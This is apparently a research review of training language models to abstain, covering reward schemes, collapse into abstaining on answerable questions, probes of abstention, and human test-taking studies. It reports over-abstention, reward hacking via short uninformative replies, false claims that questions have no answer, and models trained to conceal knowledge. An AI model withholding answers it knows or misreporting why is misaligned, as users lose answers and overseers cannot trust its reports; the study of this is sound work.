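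At 0.3, Qwen's errors fell from 32.5% before training to 10.3%. But the 32.5% comes from a test without the "I don't know" option, and offering the option had already reduced errors to 27.3%. From there, training removed 17 wrong answers and 17 right ones per 100 questions, so the additional abstentions were on questions the model had about an even chance of getting right. Abstaining on those is correct when the threshold for answering is 65%, but someone who loses as much from an error as they gain from a right answer would be no better off.

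Granite's complete abstention at a reward of 0.3 is harder to defend. With a reward of 0, the same model answered about a fifth of the questions and got 71% of those right. Had it kept answering them at a reward of 0.3, it would have earned about 32 points per 100 questions, compared with 30 for abstaining on everything. The two policies earn nearly the same reward, even though only the first gives users any right answers, 15 per 100 questions. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the rise in abstention from 7% to 78% and then 100% is far too large to be chance.

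In other experiments, the threshold is a poor guide to what the model learns. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave a reward of 1 to any reply that retrieved web pages didn't contradict, and 0 otherwise. The pages can't contradict "I don't know", so it gets the same reward as a right answer, and the threshold is in effect 100%. A model that only maximised this reward would never answer. But after training, Qwen3-8B abstained on only 55% of PopQA, a set of short factual questions. Its wrong answers fell from 71% to 27%, while its right answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. When told to guess, it was as accurate as before training (about 20%), so it hadn't lost knowledge.

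One reason the model kept answering is that training usually penalises it for moving away from its original behaviour. The penalty is based on KL divergence, a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ. Chen and colleagues also stopped training if the model got more than 10% worse on any test of general ability. When they weakened the penalty in another experiment, the model earned its reward by writing very short, uninformative replies.

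*To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite failure in agents trained to search Wikipedia before answering. A right answer earned 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention 0.05, so the agent should have answered whenever it had more than a 5% chance of being right. Instead, an agent trained without any example searches abstained 99.9% of the time. With no reward for abstaining, the same training produced an agent that got 49% of the questions right.

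### How a model falls silent

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how training can drive a model to stop answering questions it can solve. Suppose a wrong answer loses 4.5 points, so that answering scores better on average than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 82%. Half the training questions are easy, with a 90% chance of a right answer, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. Answering an easy question gains 0.45 points on average, and answering a hard one loses 3.4.

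| Policy | Average reward per question |
|---|---|
| Answer everything | −1.475 |
| Answer nothing | 0 |
| Answer only the easy questions | 0.225 |

The model should end up with the last policy. To see why it may not, let *p* be its probability of answering a question. Training changes *p* by adjusting an underlying number *v*, where *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*v*)). The push on *v* from one question is proportional to

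*p*(1 − *p*) × [*g* − *β*(*v* − *v*₀)].

Here *g* is the average gain from answering, *v*₀ is the value of *v* in the original model and *β* is the strength of the pull back toward it. The collapse then proceeds as follows:

1. At first the model answers nearly everything and loses points on average.
2. The large losses on hard questions push *v* down. The questions share parameters, so *v* falls for the easy ones too, although answering them earns points.
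3. As *p* approaches 0, so does the factor *p*(1 − *p*). It is 0.25 when *p* is 50%, about 0.01 when *p* is 1% and about 0.0001 when *p* is 0.01%.
4. This factor multiplies the whole bracket. The reward for answering easy questions and the pull toward the original model therefore fade together, and almost nothing is left to bring the answers back.

The reward fades because a model that almost never answers almost never receives the points it could earn. The fading of the pull is more surprising, because developers rely on it to stop a model drifting too far. It fades because the usual form of KL divergence limits the total penalty for never answering, and the penalty curve flattens as the model nears that point. Che and colleagues show that measuring the divergence in the opposite direction would prevent this, since the penalty would then grow without limit.

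Meanwhile, the average reward rises from −1.475 toward 0. A developer watching that curve would see improvement and might not notice that the model was moving toward abstaining on every question.

#### The test on real models

Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with short factual questions. The model's first word had to be a marker for either answering or declining, so they could read its probability of answering directly. On 500 questions the model could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 100% to less than 1% within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model still got 94% to 97% of them right.

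In a control experiment, the difficult questions gave no reward signal and everything else was unchanged. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 100%, so the losses on the difficult questions had caused the abstention on easy ones.

In a single run, a model with 7 billion parameters also collapsed within ten steps and abstained on nearly every question for about 6,000 steps. It then recovered to a median probability of answering of 100%, but the mean was 65%, so it still withheld some answers. The theory allows for such a recovery but predicts that it may take extremely long.

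If a collapsed model says "I don't know", the statement is false for most of those 500 questions. This can happen without the model concealing anything, but the user still misses an answer the model could have given. A forced-answer test reveals the problem, which isn't visible in the reply or the reward curve.

#### What the proof requires

The proof needs three conditions, and removing any one of them prevents the collapse in the cases it covers:

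- Answering every question must lose points on average.
- The questions must share the part of the model that decides whether to answer, and the signal that this part reads must be bounded. If each question had its own adjustable *v*, each would settle near the right decision.
- Abstaining must be something the model chooses during training, not a rule that someone applies afterwards.

The condition about losing points is easy to meet on difficult questions. For example, net scores were mostly negative when AA-Omniscience launched. Che and colleagues suggest that *TruthRL* avoided collapse partly because its training data may not have met this condition. With retrieved documents, the Llama model already had a net score of about +5 on one question set before training.

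The mathematics covers simplified models, not ordinary language models. The experiments used ordinary language models, but with a forced choice at the first word and a mix of questions that the researchers had designed to lose points. They didn't test models that can abstain in their own words at any point in a reply. Gao and colleagues saw something similar in that more natural setting, where their Llama model rapidly reached 100% abstention when trained with the ternary reward and small batches.

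### How normalisation hides the size of the penalty

GRPO adds a different problem. It turns each reward into an *advantage*, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that reply:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose seven of eight replies abstain and one gives a wrong answer. With a penalty of 4.5, the group mean is −0.56 and the standard deviation is 1.49, so the wrong answer has an advantage of −2.65. With a penalty of 1, the mean is −0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, but the advantage is still −2.65, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty. If the one answer were right instead, its advantage would be +2.65.

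When answers are this rare, one right answer offsets one wrong answer, so the model gains from answering whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. The developer chose a penalty of 4.5 to set that threshold at 82%, but the model trains as if the penalty were 1. It learns to attempt questions that it has, for example, a 60% chance of getting right, although each attempt loses 1.2 points on average under the intended rule.

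The size of the penalty matters again when a group contains a mixture of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. For questions the model has a 50% to 82% chance of answering correctly, training then pushes in the opposite direction. Che and colleagues calculate that the model settles at about one answer per group. How often it answers such questions therefore depends on how many replies the developer samples per group, which is unrelated to the stakes.

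Normalisation may also explain why the search agent stopped answering when abstention earned a reward of 0.05. If every attempted answer in a group is wrong, normalisation makes a reward of 0.05 reinforce abstention as strongly as a reward of 1. Gao and colleagues found that, of the groups affecting abstention early in training, the most common kind contained only wrong answers and abstentions. Training on these groups always reinforces abstaining. Once every reply in a group is an abstention, the model has no difference in reward to learn from.

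### Adjusting the reward to the question

Several methods try to prevent over-abstention by estimating how hard each question is for the model. They sample several answers from the model and count how many are right.

*KARL*, the method of Gao and colleagues, gives abstaining a reward of +1 if none of the sampled answers is right and −1 if at least one is. To keep the model from abstaining on everything early in training, half of the first-stage data uses a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for everything else. When all of the first-stage data used this reward, the model stopped abstaining completely, and the second stage couldn't restore abstention because there were no abstentions left to reward.

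With Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, *KARL* produced 43% right and 17% wrong answers, compared with 35% and 12% for the ternary reward. Gao and colleagues present this as a better balance, but it also reflects a lower threshold for answering. In a group of eight replies where the other seven are all attempts, the expected rewards before normalisation favour answering whenever the model has more than about a 20% chance of being right. Whether this is an improvement depends on how serious errors are. *KARL* gained 7.8 right answers and 5.2 wrong ones per 100 questions, so if a right answer earns one point, it scores higher when a wrong answer loses less than 1.5 points. With Qwen2.5-7B, it scores higher only when a wrong answer loses less than about 0.75 points.

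*TIAR* uses the share of right answers among the model's attempts, here called *p̂*, and sets the value of abstaining at 1 − 2*p̂*. This sounds as if the threshold varies with difficulty, but it doesn't:

| Chance of being right | Answering earns | Abstaining earns, ternary reward | Abstaining earns, *TIAR* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.6 | 0 | +0.6 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | +0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |

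Answering still has the higher expected reward when the chance of being correct is above 50%, but the margin between the better choice and the worse one doubles, which could make the right decision easier to learn. Pan, Zhao and colleagues add the adjustment after normalisation because putting it directly into the reward weakened the signal from right answers and lowered accuracy.

The gains were small. On AbstentionBench, *TIAR* had a higher F1 score for abstention (which reflects both missed and unnecessary abstentions) than the ternary reward on only 17 of 31 subsets. The results come from one training run per model. There is also no reason for the threshold to vary with difficulty. A hard question already has a low chance of a right answer, and Chow's rule compares that chance with a threshold that depends on the penalties for wrong answers and abstentions.

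Zhang, Fan and colleagues developed AWA-RL to train search agents. It gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 1 − *p*^*γ* for abstaining, where *p* is the agent's estimated chance of success before this training. The developer chooses the exponent *γ*, called a "courage" factor. With *γ* = 1 the agent should answer when *p* is above 50%, and with *γ* = 0.2 it should answer when *p* is above about 25%. A further adjustment counteracts a collapse into abstaining by lowering the reward for abstention whenever the agent abstains more often than expected.

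The table compares agents that had learned from example searches before the reinforcement learning.

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 44% | 1% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 49% | 27% | 24% |
| AWA-RL, *γ* = 0.2 | 53% | 28% | 19% |

AWA-RL removed almost as many errors as the fixed reward and kept four more right answers per 100 questions. It also kept agents that started without examples from abstaining on every question. But Zhang, Fan and colleagues acknowledge that linking abstention to past success has a drawback. Models tend to do worse on topics related to minority cultures and less common languages, so people asking about these could receive "not enough information" more often than others.

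### Putting the target in the prompt

None of these rewards lets one model serve users who need different levels of accuracy, such as a quiz player and a vet. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained a single model to follow whatever accuracy target appears in the prompt. For a target *t*, a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*t*/(1 − *t*). This turns the open rubric that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests into a training method.

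An earlier attempt at this failed because the model abstained equally often whatever the target. He et al. attribute the failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which cancels out the size of the penalty, the only thing the target affects. Their method, RLEC, subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide. Without the division, large penalties can make training unstable, and the penalty is 9 at a target of 90% and 99 at a target of 99%. RLEC therefore shrinks all the rewards for high targets, gradually more as training goes on. This doesn't change which choice is better, because every reward for a given target is multiplied by the same positive number.

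Raising the target from 10% to 90% increased the abstention rate of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. When He and colleagues put the division back, the model no longer responded to the target.

The method worked much less well on obscure facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, a larger, 30-billion-parameter model knew only 8% of the answers. Its accuracy fell an average of about 37 percentage points short of the target, almost exactly the gap it would have if 8% of its answers were right at every target. Higher targets made it decline more questions, but it didn't become noticeably better at picking the ones it knew. A user who asked for 90% accuracy would have received mostly wrong answers.

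### Reporting confidence and deciding later

Another approach removes the choice to abstain from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and a separate rule decides whether the user sees the answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards). As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out, its reward is

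*y* − (*c* − *y*)²,

where *c* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second part is the Brier score, which makes an honest report the best one.

| Answer | Stated confidence | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 90% | 0.99 |
| Right | 20% | 0.36 |
| Wrong | 20% | −0.04 |
| Wrong | 90% | −0.81 |

With the Brier score alone, an obviously wrong answer given with 0% confidence would get a perfect score, while an honest attempt with a 20% chance of being right would do worse. Including *y* in the reward fixes this. A model that has a chance *q* of being right and reports it honestly earns *q*² on average, so the 20% attempt earns 0.04 and the deliberately wrong answer earns 0.

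The logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule, fails here because its penalties have no limit. If it replaces the Brier score in the reward, the honest 20% attempt earns about −0.30, while a deliberately wrong answer earns 0. Damani and colleagues confirmed this in a toy prediction task. The model trained with the logarithmic score learned to give an invalid answer with 0% confidence almost every time, and its accuracy was zero. The model trained with the Brier score kept making real predictions and got 34% right.

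Che and colleagues recommend the same approach, but with more weight on the reward for a right answer than on the Brier score. With equal weights, the average reward *q*² is almost flat near *q* = 0, so a model that gets nearly everything wrong gains little reward by improving. With the extra weight, the reward still rises appreciably as the model improves. Because the model never stops answering, the collapse described above can't start.

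They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B this way on the same mix of questions that had made it stop answering. Its confidence then passed the threshold on about 80% of the questions it knew, up from 47%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. However, they used a small trained component to read the confidence from the model's internal activity, and didn't test whether the model could state it equally well in words.

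Stated confidence can also be too coarse. In the comparison by He and colleagues, the RLCR model reported its confidence only in steps of ten percentage points, so moving the threshold from 81% to 89% would change nothing. Neither method was clearly better overall, since RLCR had the higher average score with the 4-billion-parameter model and RLEC did with the 30-billion-parameter model.

Separating the model's confidence report from the decision to abstain also makes it easier to explain an abstention to the user. When a system withholds an answer because the model reported 60% confidence and the threshold is 75%, the developer knows the reason and can tell the user. The developer can also change the threshold for a different use without retraining the model. When the model has learned when to abstain, the developer has to infer the reason for a particular "I don't know".

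### Questions with something missing

Most of these rewards give a bare "I don't know" the same score as a helpful question. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to respond to unanswerable questions by declining to guess, then either asking a question that would resolve the problem or naming the missing information. If a user asks for a prednisone dose without giving the dog's weight, such a model should say that it can't give a dose yet and ask what the dog weighs.

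This kind of training can also discourage false explanations. If the researchers removed the dog's weight, they know what is missing, and a grader can check whether the model named it. Checking the explanation is much harder when the model abstains because it lacks knowledge, since no reference answer records why it is unsure.

Some models may need very little training to abstain when they have already detected that a problem is missing information. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) used a single training problem about the cost of a 36-minute payphone call, with the initial rate left out. One copy of a model was frozen and instructed to abstain if the question was unanswerable. A second copy wrote solutions without that instruction, and training moved its word probabilities toward those of the first. The method used no reward or reference answer.

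Ten updates had this effect on Qwen3-4B:

| Version | Unanswerable questions handled correctly | Answerable questions right |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 47% | 91% |
| Original with the instruction | 75% | 90% |
| Trained on 1,120 problems | 77% | 90% |
| Trained on the payphone problem | 86% | 87% |

The improvement extended to history and graduate-level science. It disappeared when Li and Gu put the missing rate back into the problem and repeated the training, so it depended on the gap in the question. Training on the incomplete problem also led to a few more errors and unnecessary abstentions on answerable questions. The smallest model tested, with 1.7 billion parameters, did slightly worse overall after this training than with the instruction alone.

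These results fit Tsvilodub and colleagues' finding that reasoning models often identify a gap and then continue anyway. They don't show that a single example could teach a model which facts it knows, because missing knowledge, unlike a missing premise, isn't visible in the question.

### Longer answers and larger models

Nearly all these experiments use models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the largest has 30 billion. With the ternary reward in the *KARL* experiments, Llama abstained on 54% of Natural Questions, while Qwen, a model of similar size, abstained on 83%. A much larger model could therefore need a different reward, which a developer would have to find by testing.

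Training on factual questions can also affect other tasks. After Llama was trained with the ternary reward on Natural Questions, it abstained on 28% of a set of difficult reasoning problems, and its accuracy there fell from 64% to 53%. With *KARL*, it abstained on 11% and its accuracy fell only to 63%.

Most of the tests use answers of a few words, which can nearly always be classed as right, wrong or abstained. A longer answer, such as a biography, can be partly right, and a model can abstain by leaving out a single date. Chen and colleagues tested biographies, giving a reward of 1 only if the retrieved documents contradicted nothing in the text. The number of claims per biography fell from 30 to about 14, but the number of correct claims stayed almost the same, at just under 9, so the model had mostly removed false statements. As with the filters that delete doubtful claims, though, a reader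 can't tell from a shorter biography what the model left out.

All of these rewards need a grader that can recognise a right answer. Several of the studies use another language model as the grader, and the model being trained learns from its mistakes too. Questions about advice, opinions and open research problems often have no agreed answer, so developers rely more on people's judgments of which reply is better, and these raters may mark down an honest expression of uncertainty.

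## Evidence from inside the model

When a model has learned in training to say "I don't know", its developer can't tell from the words why the model said them in a particular case. A forced-answer test shows only how the model responds to a different prompt. Researchers with access to the model's internal activity can also examine what happened inside it when it declined.

In this section, a model's "I don't know" counts as sincere if its internal activity indicates that it probably can't answer the question, and that signal causes the reply. A model may have this internal signal and answer anyway, or it may decline for a reason unrelated to whether it can answer.

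### Probes and directions

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each word or word fragment. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, has 36 layers and 2,560 numbers in each list. A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts something from one of these lists, such as whether the question has an answer. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers train the probe on questions with known labels and test it on others, without changing the model.

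A common score for probes is the *AUROC*. For a probe of answerability, it is the chance that the probe scores a random answerable question higher than a random unanswerable one. A probe that does no better than chance gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

A *direction* is a particular way of changing all the numbers in the list together. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, looked for one that represents missing knowledge. They used pairs of questions such as "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" and the same question about an invented novel, *Starlight Reverie*. The method has four steps:

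1. Record the activations at the end of each question.
2. Average them over the 64 questions with real names, and separately over the 64 with invented names.
3. Subtract the first average from the second. If two of the numbers average 1 and 4 for real names and 3 and 3 for invented ones, the direction is +2 and −1.
4. Add a multiple of this difference to the activations while the model processes a new question, and see whether it abstains more often.

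The last step is activation steering, which tests whether changing the model's activations changes its reply. A probe can show only that information is present. However, a large change to the activations may have effects that the model's normal activity never would.

The pairs share nearly all their wording because any other difference between the two sets, such as topic or style, would become part of the direction. Itai and colleagues found that directions from unmatched sets had weaker effects on abstention.

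### A circuit that declines by default

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked small Gemma and Llama models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many *features*, of which only a few are active at once. Some features responded almost only to known names and others almost only to unknown ones, across all four types. For example, a known-name feature responded to "Michael Jordan", and an unknown-name feature responded to the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

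Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B abstain on nearly every question about unknown names. In one example, it also made the model decline to answer a question about a famous basketball player. The effects were weaker in the larger models. The features came from versions of the models without chat training, so chat training seems to have repurposed a signal that already existed.

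The unknown-name feature also made later parts of the model use the name less when looking up facts. A model steered with this feature may therefore be less able to find the answer, so its "I don't know" could be partly true while the steering lasts.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A circuit, or group of connected features, is active by default and makes the model reply that it lacks the information to answer. Recognizing a name suppresses this circuit.

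| Request | Recognition of the name | "Can't answer" circuit | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan's sport | Strong | Suppressed | Basketball |
| The sport of Michael Batkin, an unknown name | None | Active | Declines |
| A paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy | Weaker | Suppressed | Names a famous paper he didn't write |

In the Karpathy case, the circuit fails because the name is familiar enough to suppress the default refusal, but the model can't reliably recall the fact, so it produces a plausible answer. The model eventually declined to answer when the researchers weakened the recognition features. When they activated the "known answer" features in a question about Batkin, it answered that he played chess.

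If abstention depends on how familiar a name is, a model can make two kinds of mistake. Prednisone is a familiar name, so a model might confidently answer a question about one of the drug's rare interactions without knowing the answer. It might also decline to give a fact it has learned about someone whose name it barely recognises.

The circuit is only part of the explanation. Strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the interventions that did work had to be much stronger than normal activity. Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation. It also says the method takes a few hours of human effort even for a prompt of a few dozen words, which makes it too slow to check every abstention.

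### Two reasons to abstain, two signals

Recognising a name also doesn't show whether the question makes sense. For example, "Which sport did Michael Jordan play on the Moon?" contains a familiar name but has a false premise.

Wagner tested whether a single signal could detect both a model's lack of knowledge and faults in the question. Five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters answered questions from SelfAware, a dataset in which some questions have no definite answer. Wagner trained one simple classifier on the model's confidence, computed from the probabilities of its words, and another of the same kind on its activations at the end of the question.

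| Source | Predicting whether the answer is right (AUROC) | Predicting whether the question is answerable (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer confidence | 0.64–0.84 | 0.54–0.67 |
| Activations | 0.59–0.88 | 0.97–0.99 |

Confidence tracked correctness but predicted answerability poorly. Activations predicted answerability almost perfectly and, in the larger models, also predicted correctness fairly well. The two scores that a system would use to decide whether to answer differ more sharply. The table shows their averages for the smallest model, on a scale where the overall average is about 0.

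| Question | Confidence | Answerability score |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, model right | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Answerable, model wrong | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| Unanswerable | −0.05 | −0.90 |

One confidence threshold can't handle both reasons for abstaining. Unanswerable questions got about the same confidence as questions the model answered wrongly, so a threshold strict enough to exclude nearly all unanswerable questions would also exclude many right answers. The two-threshold method described earlier kept 12 right answers, compared with 5 for a single threshold, but the test included only 16 right answers.

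Combining both signals into one score kept 13 of the 16 right answers, but the system could no longer tell which signal had caused an abstention. With separate scores, it can tell the user either "that question has no answer" or "I don't know the answer", which seems worth losing one right answer in 16.

The near-perfect scores for answerability overstate what the activations reveal, because the wording alone shows whether many of these questions are answerable. A classifier using only the words scored 0.87 on SelfAware. On the Reddit questions, where the answerable and unanswerable ones come from the same source, the word classifier scored 0.59 and the methods based on activations scored 0.69 to 0.78. Asking a model directly whether the premise was sound scored at most 0.67.

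That advantage is modest but useful. When Wagner simply asked Llama 3.1 8B the Reddit questions, it never explicitly challenged a false premise. When told to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound ones. Wagner then gave this instruction only for the 35% of questions that the probe rated least answerable. The model now challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound ones, compared with 26% and 20% when Wagner chose the same number of questions at random. The model's activity therefore held information about faulty questions that its replies had not reflected. Many of its challenges still misidentified the fault.

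### Reading the question instead of the model

The word classifier's success on SelfAware illustrates a wider problem. A probe may predict a model's failure by detecting that the question looks hard, rather than by detecting that this model doesn't know the answer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) warns that many question sets treat questions about events after training as unknown to the model. A probe could do well on such a set just by recognising recent topics.

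*Knowing Without Naming* (2026) compared two ways of predicting whether a model would fail a question. The average failure rate of five other models on the same question, which reflects how hard the question is for models in general, predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93. A probe of the model's own activations reached only 0.58 to 0.72.

Visible text can also be as informative as activations. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that, for answers written in the ordinary way, ten simple features of the text did at least as well as probes. Probes did better on a puzzle about an ant moving around a grid, designed so that the wording of an answer contained no clues, but only on short routes, which the model could partly work out. On long routes the probe found almost nothing, as expected if there was no hidden knowledge to find.

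### What drives an abstention

Even an accurate probe may find information that the model doesn't use when deciding whether to abstain. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models, including GPT-4o, use their confidence to make this decision. They gave each model 1,000 factual questions with four options and recorded its confidence, then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. Confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second, and its effect was roughly ten times as large as that of the other factors they considered, such as the question's topic.

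They also found that Gemma 3 27B abstained less often when steered toward higher confidence and more often when steered toward lower confidence, as expected. But they built the steering direction by contrasting questions where the model strongly preferred an answer to abstaining with questions where it only slightly preferred one. The direction therefore contained some of the tendency to abstain, which makes the result less surprising. The link between confidence and abstention in the unsteered models is better evidence that many abstentions are sincere in the narrow sense.

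The format of a question can also cause abstentions. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three commercial models logic problems whose answer was always "true" or "false". When they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it about a third of the time. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word, "Cerulean", had nearly the same effect. One model's output described the word as "a placeholder for uncertainty".

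Without the extra option, the models correctly answered about 66% of the problems they had abandoned. Since guessing would get 50%, this suggests that they could solve about a third of them. Abstaining may have been reasonable on the rest, but the models usually gave the wrong reason for it. When asked whether they couldn't solve the problem or nobody could, they chose "nobody could" at least 94.6% of the time, although every problem had an answer.

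Nobody had told these models to conceal anything, so this comes close to spontaneous evasion. But researchers found it with a forced-answer test, not by reading activations. Ling and colleagues also looked inside a smaller open model, Olmo-3-7B, and found that the extra option raised the probability of "Unknown" mainly in the later layers. This measure barely distinguished unnecessary abstentions from problems the model got wrong even without the option.

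### Producing "I don't know" on demand

Steering can separate a model's expression of ignorance from its actual ignorance. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, calculated one direction for questions with missing evidence, one for unsolvable mathematics problems and one for false premises. They extracted the main component these directions shared and added it to the activations of three open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters.

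They then tested steering on TriviaQA, a set of answerable questions they had not used to find the direction. Steering made the models abstain on 88% to 93% of the questions they had previously answered. When asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony (Cleopatra), the steered Llama model replied that there was "no record of any famous historical figure" who had done so, and the steered Qwen model said the question had a false premise.

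The original answers didn't have to be right, so some of these models may not have known the answers. But Kotte's five open models of similar size got an average of 44% of TriviaQA questions wrong. If these models did about as well, at least 44% of the questions went from a right answer to an abstention, even if every wrong answer also became an abstention.

Some of the abstentions were partial. On the three sets used to find the direction, Llama withheld any answer in 97% of cases, but Qwen did so in only 28%. In another 60%, Qwen expressed doubt or rejected the question but still gave an answer. Another language model classified the responses as abstentions or not, and its labels matched human labels on 89% of a sample.

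A model's written reasoning doesn't reliably reveal such an intervention. Itai and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance, and it confidently gave a date. After they added a direction for ambiguity, its reasoning included the point that there were several bills, and its reply was a question about which one the user meant. Steering improved this reply and changed the reasoning along with it. If steering caused an unwarranted abstention, the model might write an equally plausible justification.

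Models also seem to have no single direction for all abstentions. In Qwen3-4B, the directions for ambiguity, missing knowledge and conflict with human values had similarities of only 0.09 to 0.19, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Lim and colleagues found similarities of 0.24 to 0.57 among the three directions they compared. They also found that abstention and refusal are distinct but not independent inside these models, so a developer who changes one should rerun the benchmarks for the other.

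### Withheld knowledge or missing knowledge

To catch evasion, a measurement of the model's internal activations must show that the model has the answer it isn't giving. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a forensic method in which examiners show a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible false ones and look for a stronger reaction to it. The adapted test gives the model a question with several possible answers and records the activations at the end of each answer. It then picks the answer whose activations most resemble those of right answers to other questions that the model knew.

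For the 20 kg dog, the options might be 20, 50, 100 and 200 mg. If the model declined to give a dose but its activations clearly indicated 100 mg, that would suggest it was withholding an answer.

When eight open models were instructed to give false answers, the method found the right option 70% to 87% of the time. On questions whose answers the models didn't know, it found the right option only 28% to 40% of the time, where chance was 25%. The readings also stayed high in models trained to hide what they knew. In models trained to remove the knowledge, the readings fell to about the level for unknown questions.

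Telling hidden answers from unknown ones was harder on individual questions. In three models that researchers had altered to hide answers or abilities, the internal detector separated the two with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.89. Clues from the models' behaviour scored 0.65 to 0.86, slightly better than the detector for one of the three models. The detector also requires a copy of the model from before the alteration, which a developer may have but an outside investigator often won't.

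These models mostly hid their knowledge by choosing wrong answers, not by saying "I don't know". Recognising an answer in a list is also easier than recalling it, so a model could pass the recognition test and still be unable to answer the original question. Even clear evidence that a model knew the answer wouldn't explain why it didn't give it. The reason might be a safety rule.

Dingeto acknowledges that a model trained to disguise its recognition can defeat the test. In all of these experiments, the researchers created the concealment themselves, through instructions or training, so they knew which answers the model was hiding. No known study has used an internal reading to catch evasion that arose on its own in a deployed system.

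Such a study could record the activations behind a deployed model's ordinary abstentions, then repeatedly force the model to answer the same questions. If the activations predicted which questions the model would answer reliably, and did so better than the questions' wording or other models' results, they would be evidence of withheld answers. For most leading commercial models, only the developer has the access to activations that this test requires. This is one reason most studies of activations use open models, usually with fewer than 15 billion parameters, whose abstentions may work differently from those of the systems most people use.

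## Studies of people: test-takers, listeners and raters

Exam boards had to decide how to score blank answers long before anyone tested a language model, and researchers have since measured how students respond to different scoring rules. Other experiments examine whether people notice when a speaker avoids their question. These reactions matter for language models because developers use people's ratings of replies in training.

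### Formula scoring

*Formula scoring* deducts 1/(*k* − 1) of a point for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question with *k* options, and nothing for a blank. With five options the penalty is a quarter of a point, so a random guess gains 1/5 − (4/5 × 1/4) = 0 on average. A student who can rule out one option gains an average of 1/16 of a point by guessing among the other four, and a student who can rule out two gains 1/6.

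By Chow's rule, a penalty of a quarter of a point sets the answering threshold at 20%. A student choosing among five options always thinks at least one has a 20% chance or better of being right, so leaving a blank is never the better choice. Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993) made this argument in *To Guess or Not to Guess* for any test-taker who wants the highest expected score. The exam penalty removes the reward for blind guessing, but it is much milder than the penalties some researchers propose for language models.

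Budescu and Bar-Hillel nevertheless recommended counting only right answers. Many students have goals other than maximizing their expected score, or misjudge how sure they are, so it is very hard to write instructions that suit them all.

### Who leaves questions blank

Baldiga (2012), in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, ran what amounts to a forced-answer test on people. The 406 participants first took a 20-question history test and were allowed to skip questions. Some participants lost a quarter of a point for each error, and others lost nothing. Each question had four options, so even a blind guess gained 1/16 of a point on average under the penalty. Participants then chose whether to accept a series of gambles with the same payoffs as the questions. Finally, they had to answer all 20 questions and estimate their chance of being right on each.

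Without a penalty, only one of 102 participants skipped anything. With it, the average number of skipped questions was:

| Description of the test | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| History questions | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Questions from the SAT, the US college admission test | 1.1 | 2.0 |

Attitudes to risk explain part of the gap, but less than half, according to the published version of *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*. About 65% of men and 80% of women turned down a gamble with a 30% chance of winning a point and a 70% chance of losing a quarter of a point, although accepting it gains an eighth of a point on average. Differences in knowledge don't explain the gap, since women skipped more questions than men who got the same number right in the forced round. Neither does confidence, which was similar once Baldiga took right and wrong answers into account.

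Among people with equal knowledge, each skipped question lowered the score by nearly a quarter of a point. This is the expected loss from withholding an answer that has just under a 40% chance of being right. Answering raises the expected score whenever that chance is above 20%, so these people abstained too often.

Participants also skipped fewer questions when they heard that the test came from the SAT, although the payoffs were the same. Baldiga suggests that this may have reminded them of the usual advice to guess after ruling out an option. But according to *The effect of the attitude towards risk/ambiguity on examination*, students leave more blanks when examiners stress that the penalty is severe.

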